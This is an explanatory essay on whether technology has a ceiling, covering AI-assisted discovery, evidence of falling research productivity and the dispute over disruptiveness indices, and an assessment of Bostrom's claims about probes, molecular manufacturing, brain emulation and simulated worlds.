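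In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, they model researchers who use an AI's predictions to decide which expensive tests to run first. Suppose one compound in a million works. A chemist who tests them at random will need about a million tests on average. If an AI can reliably place the right compound among its top thousand, the chemist needs at most a thousand tests. But Agrawal and colleagues find in *Superhuman Science* that better predictions can also increase the total amount of testing, presumably because projects that used to be hopeless become worth trying.

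In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) expects AI to do best when there are too many options to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Choosing a drug molecule meets these conditions. There are about 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, and AI can screen billions of them. But drug companies also have to choose a disease target, find a mechanism and run clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

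Oettl multiplies the productivities of the different stages together and says that a bottleneck at any one of them constrains the whole process. But in a product, a tenfold gain at one stage multiplies the total by ten, however slow the others are. Adding up the time each stage takes is more realistic. If finding a molecule takes three years and the trials take ten, instant design cuts the total from thirteen years to ten. AI could help more if the molecules it chose failed less often in trials. Software is different because programmers can do nearly all the testing on a computer, so an AI can go through the whole process thousands of times.

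The need for a clear measure of success also limits what this kind of search can find. An AI can look for a stronger magnet because people know what a strong magnet is. It is much less useful for finding abilities that nobody has thought of wanting, which Deutsch and Kauffman expect technology to keep producing. Oettl cites a study of 41 million scientific papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but studied a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Some of the difference in output may exist because productive scientists adopted AI sooner. If the narrowing is real and continues, AI might help people reach the limits of familiar technologies sooner while leaving other parts of the space unexplored.

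### Are useful combinations too rare?

Something can be very rare in a big enough space and still be plentiful, so Akerlof's chicken ice cream doesn't show that useful inventions will soon run out. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and estimated that about one in 100 billion could bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible stretches of that length, so by their estimate about 10⁹³ of them would bind to ATP.

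All of those proteins do the same thing, however, so Bostrom would count them as a single capability. Binding to a molecule is also fairly easy, and proteins that do something harder are probably much rarer.

How the useful designs are arranged also matters. In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury pointed out in *Nature* that proteins are so specific that it is hard to see how evolution found them, as Hampton (2014) recounts in *The New View of Proteins*. John Maynard Smith answered the next year with a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. He argued that evolution could work only if functional proteins were connected in the same way.

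Inventors who improve an existing design one part at a time also depend on such connections. Agrawal and colleagues call a space "rugged" if the effect of changing one part depends on many of the others. In a very rugged space, a useful design might have no useful neighbours, so people could keep improving their existing designs without ever finding it. Such a design would be a good candidate for the kind of technology Bostrom describes as possible but always too difficult to develop. A useful invention that is rare but well connected is much less of a problem for his conjecture.

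Biologists can study this better than economists, because they can make huge numbers of random designs and measure how well each one works. If they did this for many different tasks, they could see how quickly designs become rarer as they get better, and whether small changes lead from one good design to another. They would still face Jones's problem, since they can't learn from six trillion tries about designs rarer than one in six trillion. But enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, have a known physical limit, because an enzyme can't work faster than its target molecules drift into it. Evolution has brought at least a few natural enzymes close to this limit by small steps.

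Materials are harder to judge. Oettl mentions the 2.2 million new crystal structures that AI has predicted, but a list of crystals doesn't show how many are useful, or for what. Graphene already exists, and people have a good idea of why nothing could be much stronger. But there is no generally accepted maximum temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure, so measuring a large random sample of those crystals would tell us much more about superconductivity than about strength.

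## What falling research productivity shows

If good inventions are getting rarer, researchers should have to work harder for each improvement. Economists have found this in almost every field they have checked. It could mean that technology is nearing a ceiling, but ideas could also keep getting harder to find without ever running out.

### How much a researcher achieves

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth of a technology as the product of two things:

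growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the yearly percentage improvement per researcher. The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so equipment counts as well as people. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research when skilled workers earn $100,000 a year has 10,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money goes on machines.

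The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Chipmakers sustained that rate from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

If the research effort of 1971 is one unit, that unit produced 35 percentage points of growth a year. In 2014, 18 units produced the same 35 points, so each unit produced 35/18, or about 1.9. A fall by a factor of 18 over 43 years is (ln 18)/43, or 6.7% a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

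Bloom and colleagues did similar calculations for crops, medicine, companies and the whole American economy.

| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | About 7% | 10 years |
| Seeds | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | About 5% | 14 years |
| Medicines | New drugs approved | 3.5% | 20 years |
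| Companies | Growth in sales and similar measures | About 10% | 7 years |
| American economy | Total factor productivity | 5.1% | 13 years |

They also looked at deaths from disease. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one year.

Total factor productivity is how much people produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. After the 1930s, American research effort grew 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity slowed by nearly half, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes the conclusion that Americans must double their research effort every 13 years to offset the increased difficulty of finding ideas.

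The economy-wide figure alone would be weak evidence. If people keep inventing new kinds of product, researchers spread out over more of them, and overall research productivity could fall even if research on each product worked as well as ever. So Bloom and colleagues studied single products, and found that research productivity had fallen there too.

A writer at the blog Nintil pointed out that the chip estimate depends heavily on Intel, and suggested that some companies might have got worse at research while ideas got no harder to find. That may explain part of the fall in research productivity. But Intel was still one of the most advanced chipmakers in 2014, so it is hard to name a rival that was finding the same improvements with less research.

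A blogger in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, asking why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Chips in 2014 held about three million times as many transistors as chips in 1971. With 18 times the researchers, each researcher was adding over 150,000 times as many transistors a year. Whether research has become less productive therefore depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Percentages are the better choice for most purposes, since a thousand extra transistors mattered a lot in 1971 and would be worthless now, but choosing them is a judgement about value.

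Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, but it fell much more slowly per doubling of technology. In chips it halved every ten years, but chips went through five doublings in that time, so it fell by only about 13% with each doubling. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology improved by less than 2%. It therefore fell by about 3% for each 1% improvement in technology, and at that rate a doubling of technology would cut it to about an eighth.

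### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for a slowdown in 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. Their index is

CD = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − 2*f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ),

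where the sum runs over the *n* later papers that cite either the paper in question or its references. For each of these, *f* is 1 if it cites the paper and *b* is 1 if it cites any of the paper's references. Otherwise they are 0. Suppose that ten later papers are relevant, of which five cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. The index is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. It runs from −1, for work that consolidates what people already knew, to 1, for work that completely replaces it.

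Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because biologists stopped citing the rival model. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's Nobel-winning paper on how to calculate the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22 because it made the theorems it built on more useful.

Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. In the 1950s, paper titles often used verbs such as "produce" or "measure", and by 2010 they more often used "improve" or "enhance". But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant, so they became a smaller share of a growing total.

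#### The dispute over the data

Park and colleagues ignored patents from before 1976, and Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, attribute 88% of the measured fall in disruptiveness to such gaps. As heise online's *Measurement error* explains, a patent from 1980 mostly builds on older ones. If the database leaves those out, later patents don't appear to cite them, and the 1980 patent looks disruptive. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, the corrected average disruptiveness score for 1980 is 0.09 instead of 0.39, and it fell only to 0.04 by 2005. The number of highly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

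Vincent Holst, a doctoral student in Brussels, and his colleagues found a similar fault in the data on papers. If a database lists no references for a paper, then *b* is 0 for every paper that cites it, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The Economist reported in August 2026 that the original analysis included about 970,000 papers with this score, most of them with no listed references. Holst's team checked a random hundred and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older papers, so the average score would have fallen over time even if science had not changed. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), the team showed that the decline appears even with random citations if papers with no listed references are kept in the data.

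*Nature* published their criticism on 12 August 2026 with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. Park's employer, the business school INSEAD, says the three repeated the analysis with the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model, and still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also object that a fifth of the works in the critics' data are non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books. VUB, Holst's university, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

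Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, take no side between Park and colleagues and their critics. They point out that Park and colleagues could not share the commercial database they used, so the critics had to work with a different one, and each side now blames the other's data.

The index has other problems. As scientists publish more, reference lists grow longer, and a longer list is more likely to include both a discovery and its predecessors. This lowers the index even if the discoveries don't change. According to The Economist, Alexander Petersen and his colleagues corrected for this and concluded that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. In *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argue that a high score in the social sciences mostly reflects relabelled ideas and missing citations.

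The patent decline is therefore probably mostly an error. Some decline in papers may be real, but nobody has established how much. Even a large decline would be poor evidence about a ceiling on technology, because consolidating work also makes people more capable. Examples of such work include a Monsanto patent on a herbicide-resistant soybean, which scores −0.85, and Kohn and Sham's method, which chemists use all the time.

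### After AI tools came into use

Bloom and colleagues' data end before researchers had modern AI. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports that scientists who use large language models post 36–60% more manuscripts. It also reports that, in the study of 41 million papers that Oettl cites, scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22% where they adopted AI.

These studies count papers, and a scientist who writes twice as many may not have discovered twice as much. Among manuscripts written with AI, those with more complex prose are less likely to be published. This reverses the old pattern and suggests that polished writing has become a worse sign of good research.

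Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, writes that American productivity growth has stayed close to its low average since 1973, apart from the computer boom around 2000. New tools can take decades to affect such figures, so this doesn't rule out a large effect later.

Bloom and colleagues' method would still work for research done by AI, because a laboratory's computing bill counts as research spending. Research productivity would rise if AI let laboratories achieve more with each dollar, whereas higher spending alone would raise the number of effective researchers instead.

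### Why research might have become less productive

The simplest explanation is that people made the easy discoveries first. Park and colleagues doubt this because disruptiveness fell in every field, and different fields are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time. Their argument is weak if the critics are even partly right, since missing references would also produce a fall in every field. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell at different rates, from 3.5% a year for drugs to about 7% for chips, so the explanation remains plausible.

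Another economist, Benjamin Jones, blames falling research productivity on the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that American inventors were getting their first patent about 0.6 years later each decade, and were working in larger teams on narrower specialties. Longer training can't explain much by itself. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of their career, whereas research productivity in the economy fell by a factor of 41. Ritter likewise notes that the number of researchers has grown a great deal even after adjusting for longer training. Specialization might matter more, because someone who knows only a small part of a subject may never see how it connects with the rest.

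Institutions may have got worse. The White House's science office blames the agencies that fund research and the universities that do it. Persuasion describes scientists who must compete for grants with a success rate of around 10%, so they choose safe projects that will reliably yield papers. In a survey of American scientists, 69% said that projects with quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

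Scientists are also older than they used to be. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports a study of 12.5 million careers by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues, which found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age. After the United States ended compulsory retirement for academics in 1994, its scholars began citing older papers than their British counterparts did. These explanations fit universities best. They would account for the fall in research productivity at chip and seed companies only if those companies depended heavily on university research.

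Measurement error may explain part of the fall. Economists find it hard to count free services such as online maps, so they may underestimate recent growth. But research productivity also fell for transistors and corn, where output is easy to count.

Researchers might also have moved to problems with lower returns. In medicine, a new drug has to improve on existing drugs, many of which are now cheap, so a company can spend heavily on a small improvement for a rare condition. But research still pays well on average. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal research outside defence adds $2 to $5 to the economy over three decades. The same small percentage gain is worth more in a richer economy, so it can make sense to hire more researchers even as each one achieves less. So productivity has fallen partly because people have chosen to do more research.

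### Does it mean that a ceiling is near?

Research productivity can fall for decades while a technology is still far from its limit. In chips, it fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, yet chips in 2025 could still become about 200 times more efficient with present technology, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Forethought. Corn is similar. American farmers harvest about 180 bushels an acre on average, but a Virginia farmer won a contest in 2023 with more than 620.

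The figures for the whole economy are also consistent with technology improving without limit. If each 1% improvement makes research 3% less productive, technology rises with the cube root of all the research people have ever done. A civilization that did a trillion times as much research as humanity has so far would then be 10,000 times as productive. Extrapolating a trend that far is unreliable, but it shows that a steep fall in research productivity is compatible with enormous further progress. Rescher's rule, under which each step takes ten times the effort of the last, implies much less progress for the same effort.

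The supply of researchers might run out before technology reaches any ceiling. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. The country has roughly 1.6 million researchers, and another 23-fold increase would take more than a fifth of its workforce. A further 23-fold increase after that would need more people than the country has. Unless machines did the research, growth would slow and technology would stall far below any ceiling.

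#### What a real limit looks like

In 1925, American steam power stations turned about 14% of the heat in their fuel into electricity. By 1950 they turned 24%, and by 1965 about 33%. The average has barely changed since, and is about half the Carnot limit for the steam they used, which was over 60%. Engineers had tried hotter steam, but the metal did not last at those temperatures.

Other engineers then got past the limit set by the metal by burning gas at about 1,600°C in a turbine with cooled blades and using the exhaust to boil water for a second, steam-driven turbine. The best of these stations reach about 64% efficiency. The limit behind the flat line after 1965 applied only to steam, so it would have been a mistake to infer a ceiling on all power stations from it.

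Solar cells made only of silicon are much closer to their limit, which physicists put at 29.4%. The table shows the best efficiency anyone had achieved in a laboratory.

| Period | Record efficiency | Yearly growth | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1985 | 6% to 20% | 3.9% | 60% |
| 1985–1999 | 20% to 25% | 1.6% | 53% |
| 1999–2017 | 25% to 26.7% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 2017–2025 | 26.7% to 27.8% | 0.5% | 41% |

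Yearly growth in efficiency fell to about an eighth of its early rate, although the solar industry and its research budgets became far larger after 2000. No amount of research could have restored the old rate, since growth of 3.9% a year from 27.8% would pass the limit in less than two years. Researchers have responded much as the power engineers did. By 2025 they had put a layer of another material, perovskite, on top of silicon and passed 34% efficiency.

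Chipmakers maintained the same growth, but they had to hire many more researchers to do it. In solar cells, growth collapsed regardless of spending. Research productivity fell in both cases, so the more useful sign of a ceiling is that extra effort no longer produces growth.

By that standard the American economy looks a little worse than chips. Income per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973 and has grown by about 1.4% a year since 2000, according to Ritter, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. But growth can also slow this way when progress keeps getting harder, even if technology has no ceiling. Under the cube-root rule, research effort must grow by 6% a year to sustain growth of 2%. If effort grew by only 4% a year, growth would eventually fall to 1.3%.

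#### Telling the two apart

Economists could plot research productivity against the level of technology instead of against time. If a technology can keep improving without limit, in the way Bloom and colleagues describe, every doubling lowers research productivity by roughly the same factor. Near a limit, each doubling takes far more research than the last, until another is impossible. The efficiency of silicon solar cells doubled from 6% to 12% and again to 24%, and will never double again. If chip research, which lost about 13% of its productivity per doubling, began to lose 30% and then 60%, that would suggest a limit on the present way of making chips. This faster decline may appear late, however, as it does in the version of Jones's model with a maximum.

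When steam stations and silicon cells reached the end of one approach, people moved to another with more room for improvement. If new approaches keep arriving, and early research on them is as productive as it was on the old ones, then limits in particular fields are weak evidence about technology as a whole. If each new approach offers less improvement than the one it replaces, a general ceiling becomes more likely. Bloom and colleagues' results for the whole economy suggest that new fields have not fully made up for the decline in old ones, but that could be because too few researchers have moved into the new ones.

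The best test of whether a field is near its limit would be a sudden, very large increase in research, which AI might provide. Under the cube-root rule, ten times as much research as people have ever done would make the economy a little over twice as productive. If a field got its expected share of that gain, it would still have room to improve. If it gained almost nothing, even after slow steps such as clinical trials had finished, it would probably be close to a limit, or at least to the limit of its present methods.

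## What mature civilizations are said to be able to do

We can't infer the limits of technology from the history of research, so people who want to describe a technologically mature civilization start from physics and ask what it would allow engineers to build. Some of the resulting claims have much better support than others.

### What Bostrom claims

The examples in Bostrom's 2013 paper include self-replicating space probes, redesigned human biology, and extremely powerful computers. A mature civilization could use these computers to run whole-brain emulations, which are working copies of particular brains, and entirely artificial minds that are conscious and superintelligent. He adds that people today may be unable to imagine some of its other capabilities.

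*Deep Utopia* adds close control over one's own mind. *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, defines Bostrom's term for this, "autopotency", as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. Bostrom imagines an AI editing new skills into a person's brain, so that nobody would need to study, and tiny robots that condition the body during sleep. He also imagines an "exoskin", a layer of sensors too thin to see or feel, that would pull your hand off a hot plate without any pain. Astral Codex Ten describes people who could choose to feel, on a walk in the woods, a mixture of a new parent's joy and a scientist's excitement at a discovery.

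### What would stay scarce

Bostrom grants that some things would remain out of reach. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, he gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on rank. Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that people want more of them as they get richer, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Bostrom replies that some of this competition is a coordination failure that people could agree to end. If the billionaires really controlled their own minds, they could also stop wanting the yacht.

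Some tasks can't be handed to a machine either. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, having a robot do it won't give her what she wants. Bostrom thinks many traditions work like this.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underplays such limits. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that once any advanced AI can copy itself and pass on its traits, its descendants will multiply and compete for land and energy. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will find that ten thousand other superintelligences have different plans for it. Exponential growth supports his argument, since a population that grows by 1% a year multiplies by about 10⁴³ in ten thousand years, while nothing can travel far enough in that time to reach more than a few hundred billion stars. Bostrom also warns that population could grow until wealth per person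 falls back to a low level. A civilization could avoid this only by controlling reproduction everywhere, which is a political rather than a technological achievement.

### Exploratory engineering and its record

Exploratory engineering means working out from known physical laws what people could build before anyone can build it. Bostrom, following Drexler, calls it theoretical applied science. An engineer who only wants to show that something is possible can choose a clumsy design with large safety margins instead of looking for the best one, since a better design would work if the clumsy one would.

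Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation says that a rocket's gain in speed is

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. A simple gunpowder rocket has an exhaust speed of about one kilometre per second, so it would have to weigh 73,000 times as much full as empty. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives about 4.5, and the ratio falls to 12. Tsiolkovsky was right to prefer liquid fuels to gunpowder, though chemists later made solid fuels good enough to put satellites into orbit.

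In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world with three satellites above the equator, each circling the Earth once a day so that it appeared to stand still. The first satellite in such an orbit was launched about 19 years later. Clarke expected people to live on board and look after the equipment, but the satellites that were built had no crew. Bostrom's conjecture needs this kind of success, in which a forecast gets the capability right even if it gets the device wrong.

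Epoch AI admits that it picked examples to illustrate its point, and that the picture might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. One failure is the interstellar ramjet, which the physicist Robert Bussard proposed in 1960. It would scoop up hydrogen from space with a magnetic field and fuse it for thrust, so it would never run out of fuel. The design broke no law of physics that Bussard had considered, but later calculations found that the fuel would radiate away far more energy than it produced and that the scoop would need absurdly large magnets.

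A fair test of exploratory engineering would take every serious proposal published in some period and count how many worked. Without such a test, the best way to judge a proposal is by how much its author had to assume.

### Three kinds of support

A claim has the strongest support when living things already do something similar, since that shows physics allows it. A detailed calculation is weaker evidence, as cases like the ramjet show. Extrapolation from present trends without a worked-out design is the weakest.

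By this standard, the claim that a mature civilization could redesign human biology is fairly safe. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so physics does not limit a large mammal to a human lifespan, although nobody knows how to make an adult human live that long. Control over mental states also has a crude natural precedent. In 2019 geneticists described a Scottish woman who hardly ever feels pain or anxiety because mutations raise the level of a natural chemical in her body. But she can't switch these feelings on and off, and her case is not evidence that anyone could write a new language into a brain overnight.

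Evolution has produced minds, so artificial minds are presumably possible. Whether a machine could be conscious is harder to assess, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. The claim about extremely powerful computers is based on detailed calculations.

### Space probes

A self-replicating probe would land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onwards. An acorn is a good natural precedent for the copying. It weighs a few grams and grows into a tree that produces thousands more acorns from air, water and soil.

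In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, proposed that robots take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the digging for the next, so the work would speed up exponentially and finish in about 31 years. The Sun gives off ample energy for this, since pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or 80 minutes of the Sun's output.

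The swarm would then power electromagnetic guns that fired probes at other galaxies, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down. At half the speed of light, they could reach about 116 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about four billion. The six hours in the title is roughly how long the Sun takes to give off the energy needed for the launches.

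Armstrong and Sandberg considered a 30-gram replicator and a 1980 design that weighs about 500 tonnes, but the difference matters surprisingly little. A probe that slows down from half the speed of light using exhaust that leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, about the best that fusion could do, must weigh 243 times as much at launch as on arrival. With that extra mass included, launching one 30-gram probe to each of the 116 million galaxies would take a thirtieth of a second of the Sun's output, and launching the 500-tonne version would take six days of it.

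Other assumptions are much harder to check. Robots must be able to mine a planet and build their own replacements with practically no human labour. A microgram of dust hits a probe at half the speed of light with the energy of about three kilograms of TNT, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for sending spares. The probe must still work when it arrives. At that speed, Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is five million years away, and most others are billions of years away. The two Voyagers, the oldest working spacecraft, have lasted about half a century. Living things have preserved genetic information for over three billion years, but only by constantly copying it and discarding the failures, and a coasting probe would need some way to do the same.

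The energy figures are therefore solid, and travel between nearby stars looks much safer than travel between galaxies because the trips take only decades or centuries. Epoch AI reports that humanity could launch such a project within decades. The date depends on how soon people have the robots, which can't be worked out from the physics.

### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules precisely, instead of letting them find each other by chance. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated how such machines might work in a vacuum, including a desktop factory that could make its own weight in products in about an hour. That speed alone doesn't make the proposal implausible, since a bacterium in rich broth doubles its weight in 20 minutes.

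In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley raised two objections to the idea of a machine that controls every atom in a reaction. He argued that it would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms themselves. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

Drexler answered that his machines would have no such fingers. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, already join molecules in a programmed order without running into either problem. Smalley then changed his argument. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, he wrote that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that no living thing makes steel, copper or crystals of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines could not make such materials either if they worked in water, and asked what chemistry they would use if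 they worked in a vacuum.

Drexler had the stronger case in the argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was fair, and only laboratory work can answer it. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and push others into the gaps by mechanical force alone. This shows at least one such reaction works in a vacuum. A factory would need hundreds of kinds of reaction, each almost free of errors.

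Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, whether the idea was feasible. Their 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, did not call it impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions, speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. Nobody has since built a machine of this kind that makes a useful product or a copy of itself. The parts of the idea that resemble biology have strong support, but the case for a factory that makes diamond or steel rests only on a calculation that experts dispute.

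The 30-gram probe and the exoskin would probably need something like Drexler's machines, so doubts about molecular manufacturing apply to them too. The 500-tonne probe might not need such machines.

### Brain emulation

Scanning a brain is the first of Bostrom's three steps for copying a mind onto a computer, and the only one that has made steady, measurable progress. By 1986 biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a millimetre-long worm. In 2024 a collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. By 2026 nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

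From the worm to the fly, the size of the largest complete brain map doubled about every four years. At that rate, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive early in the twenty-second century. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and better software for tracing neurons could speed up progress considerably. Storage is also a problem. Researchers needed 1.4 petabytes for a cubic millimetre of human brain, so a whole brain would need over a million petabytes.

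The worm is the clearest example of why a wiring map is not an emulation. Biologists have had its map for forty years, but nobody has a model that reproduces everything the animal does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next, how chemicals that drift between cells change their behaviour, or how the connections change when the worm learns. Models of the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built one from the wiring and the signalling chemical each neuron probably uses. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed, though a model can do that without behaving like any particular fly.

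Computing power is less of an obstacle to emulating a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in a 2008 report that emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if the pattern of nerve impulses is enough, 10²² if the electrical state of each part of each cell matters, and 10²⁵ if its chemistry does. The fastest supercomputers already perform about 2 × 10¹⁸. But nobody knows which level of detail is enough, and a scan of a dead brain might miss some of what matters.

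Brains are proof that physics allows minds to run on about 20 watts, but not that anyone can copy a brain, because no animal passes on its memories that way. Whole-brain emulation is therefore an extrapolation from small brains, though people have thought about it in some detail.

### Simulated worlds

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts from the claim that a mature civilization could simulate the whole mental history of humanity. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. This comes to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, ten times the total he gave, but the error doesn't affect his argument. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, by an estimate he took from designs like Drexler's, so it could run the simulation in a tiny fraction of a second. *Simulation Typology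 and Termination Risks* (2019) allows up to 10²⁰ operations a second for each mind, and even at that rate the simulation would take only about 15 milliseconds.

The planet-sized computer is doubtful. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would produce 3 × 10²¹ watts of heat at Landauer's limit, and an Earth-sized planet would have to be hotter than 3,000 kelvin to radiate that heat away. But the simulation does not need a computer that fast. Its 10³⁷ operations would take less energy at that limit than the Earth absorbs from sunlight in half a second. With the best chips of 2025, they would take about three months of that sunlight.

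In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza published a paper that seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that it is nearly impossible for people to be living in a simulation. He used Bekenstein's bound to calculate that the Earth could contain at most about 10⁷⁵ bits of information. Writing that many bits at the temperature of empty space would take the full mass-energy of about 140,000 suns. Simulating the visible universe would be much less feasible even than simulating the Earth.

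Bostrom and Vazza estimated the requirements of different simulations. Vazza's reproduces the planet in full physical detail, while Bostrom's reproduces minds and fills in their surroundings only where somebody is looking. Vazza's figure also strongly favours his conclusion, because the Earth holds far less information than Bekenstein's bound allows. It has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and describing their actual state might take 10⁵¹ bits. Erasing those bits once, at the same temperature, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a minute. But atoms in a solid vibrate about 10¹³ times a second. If the computer overwrote its description at each vibration, one simulated second would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. Simulating history atom by atom is therefore infeasible, unless a reversible computer could avoid most of the erasing.

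Vazza also considered a coarser Earth, just detailed enough to match what physicists see when they detect very energetic neutrinos, which can pass through the whole planet. He found that simulating it would still need astronomical amounts of power. A simulator could instead invent the detector readings, but would then have to keep them consistent with each other. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* notes that simulators may have less control over glitches in simulations that use less computation.

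*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that programmers outside our universe would face the same limits on computation as we do, whereas Vazza claims only that a universe *like ours* could not simulate ours. This dispute doesn't matter for technological maturity, which concerns what a civilization could do in this universe. A mature civilization could easily supply the computing for billions of human-like minds, if it knew how to make them.

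### Which conclusions rest on the weakest claims

| Capability | Best support | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign of human biology | Living things: some mammals live 200 years | How to change adults safely |
| Artificial minds | Living things: evolution produced minds | Whether a machine can be conscious |
| Control over one's mental states | Living things, crudely: a few people hardly ever feel pain | Precise editing of feelings or skills |
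| Extremely powerful computers | Calculation | Cooling and materials on a planetary scale |
| Self-replicating probes | Living things for the copying, calculation for the journey | A probe that works after millions of years |
| Molecular manufacturing | Living things for proteins, disputed calculation for hard materials | A general-purpose factory |
| Whole-brain emulation | Extrapolation from small brains | A copy that behaves like the original |
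| Simulated worlds full of people | Calculation for the computing, extrapolation for the minds | Everything that emulation lacks |

The largest estimates in writing about the far future depend on emulation. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if a billion at a time lived there for a billion years, which requires no new technology. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, the estimate is at least 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives, but this requires the probes or something like them. If future minds run mostly on computers, the estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

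Emulation therefore multiplies the total by 10²⁰, so even someone who gives it a 1% chance of working will get nearly all of the expected value from it. The least supported entry in the table thus determines the result. Artificial minds could take the place of emulations, but the result would then depend on whether they were conscious. Bostrom's practical conclusion requires far fewer lives. Even with 10¹⁶, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, if future lives count as much as present ones.

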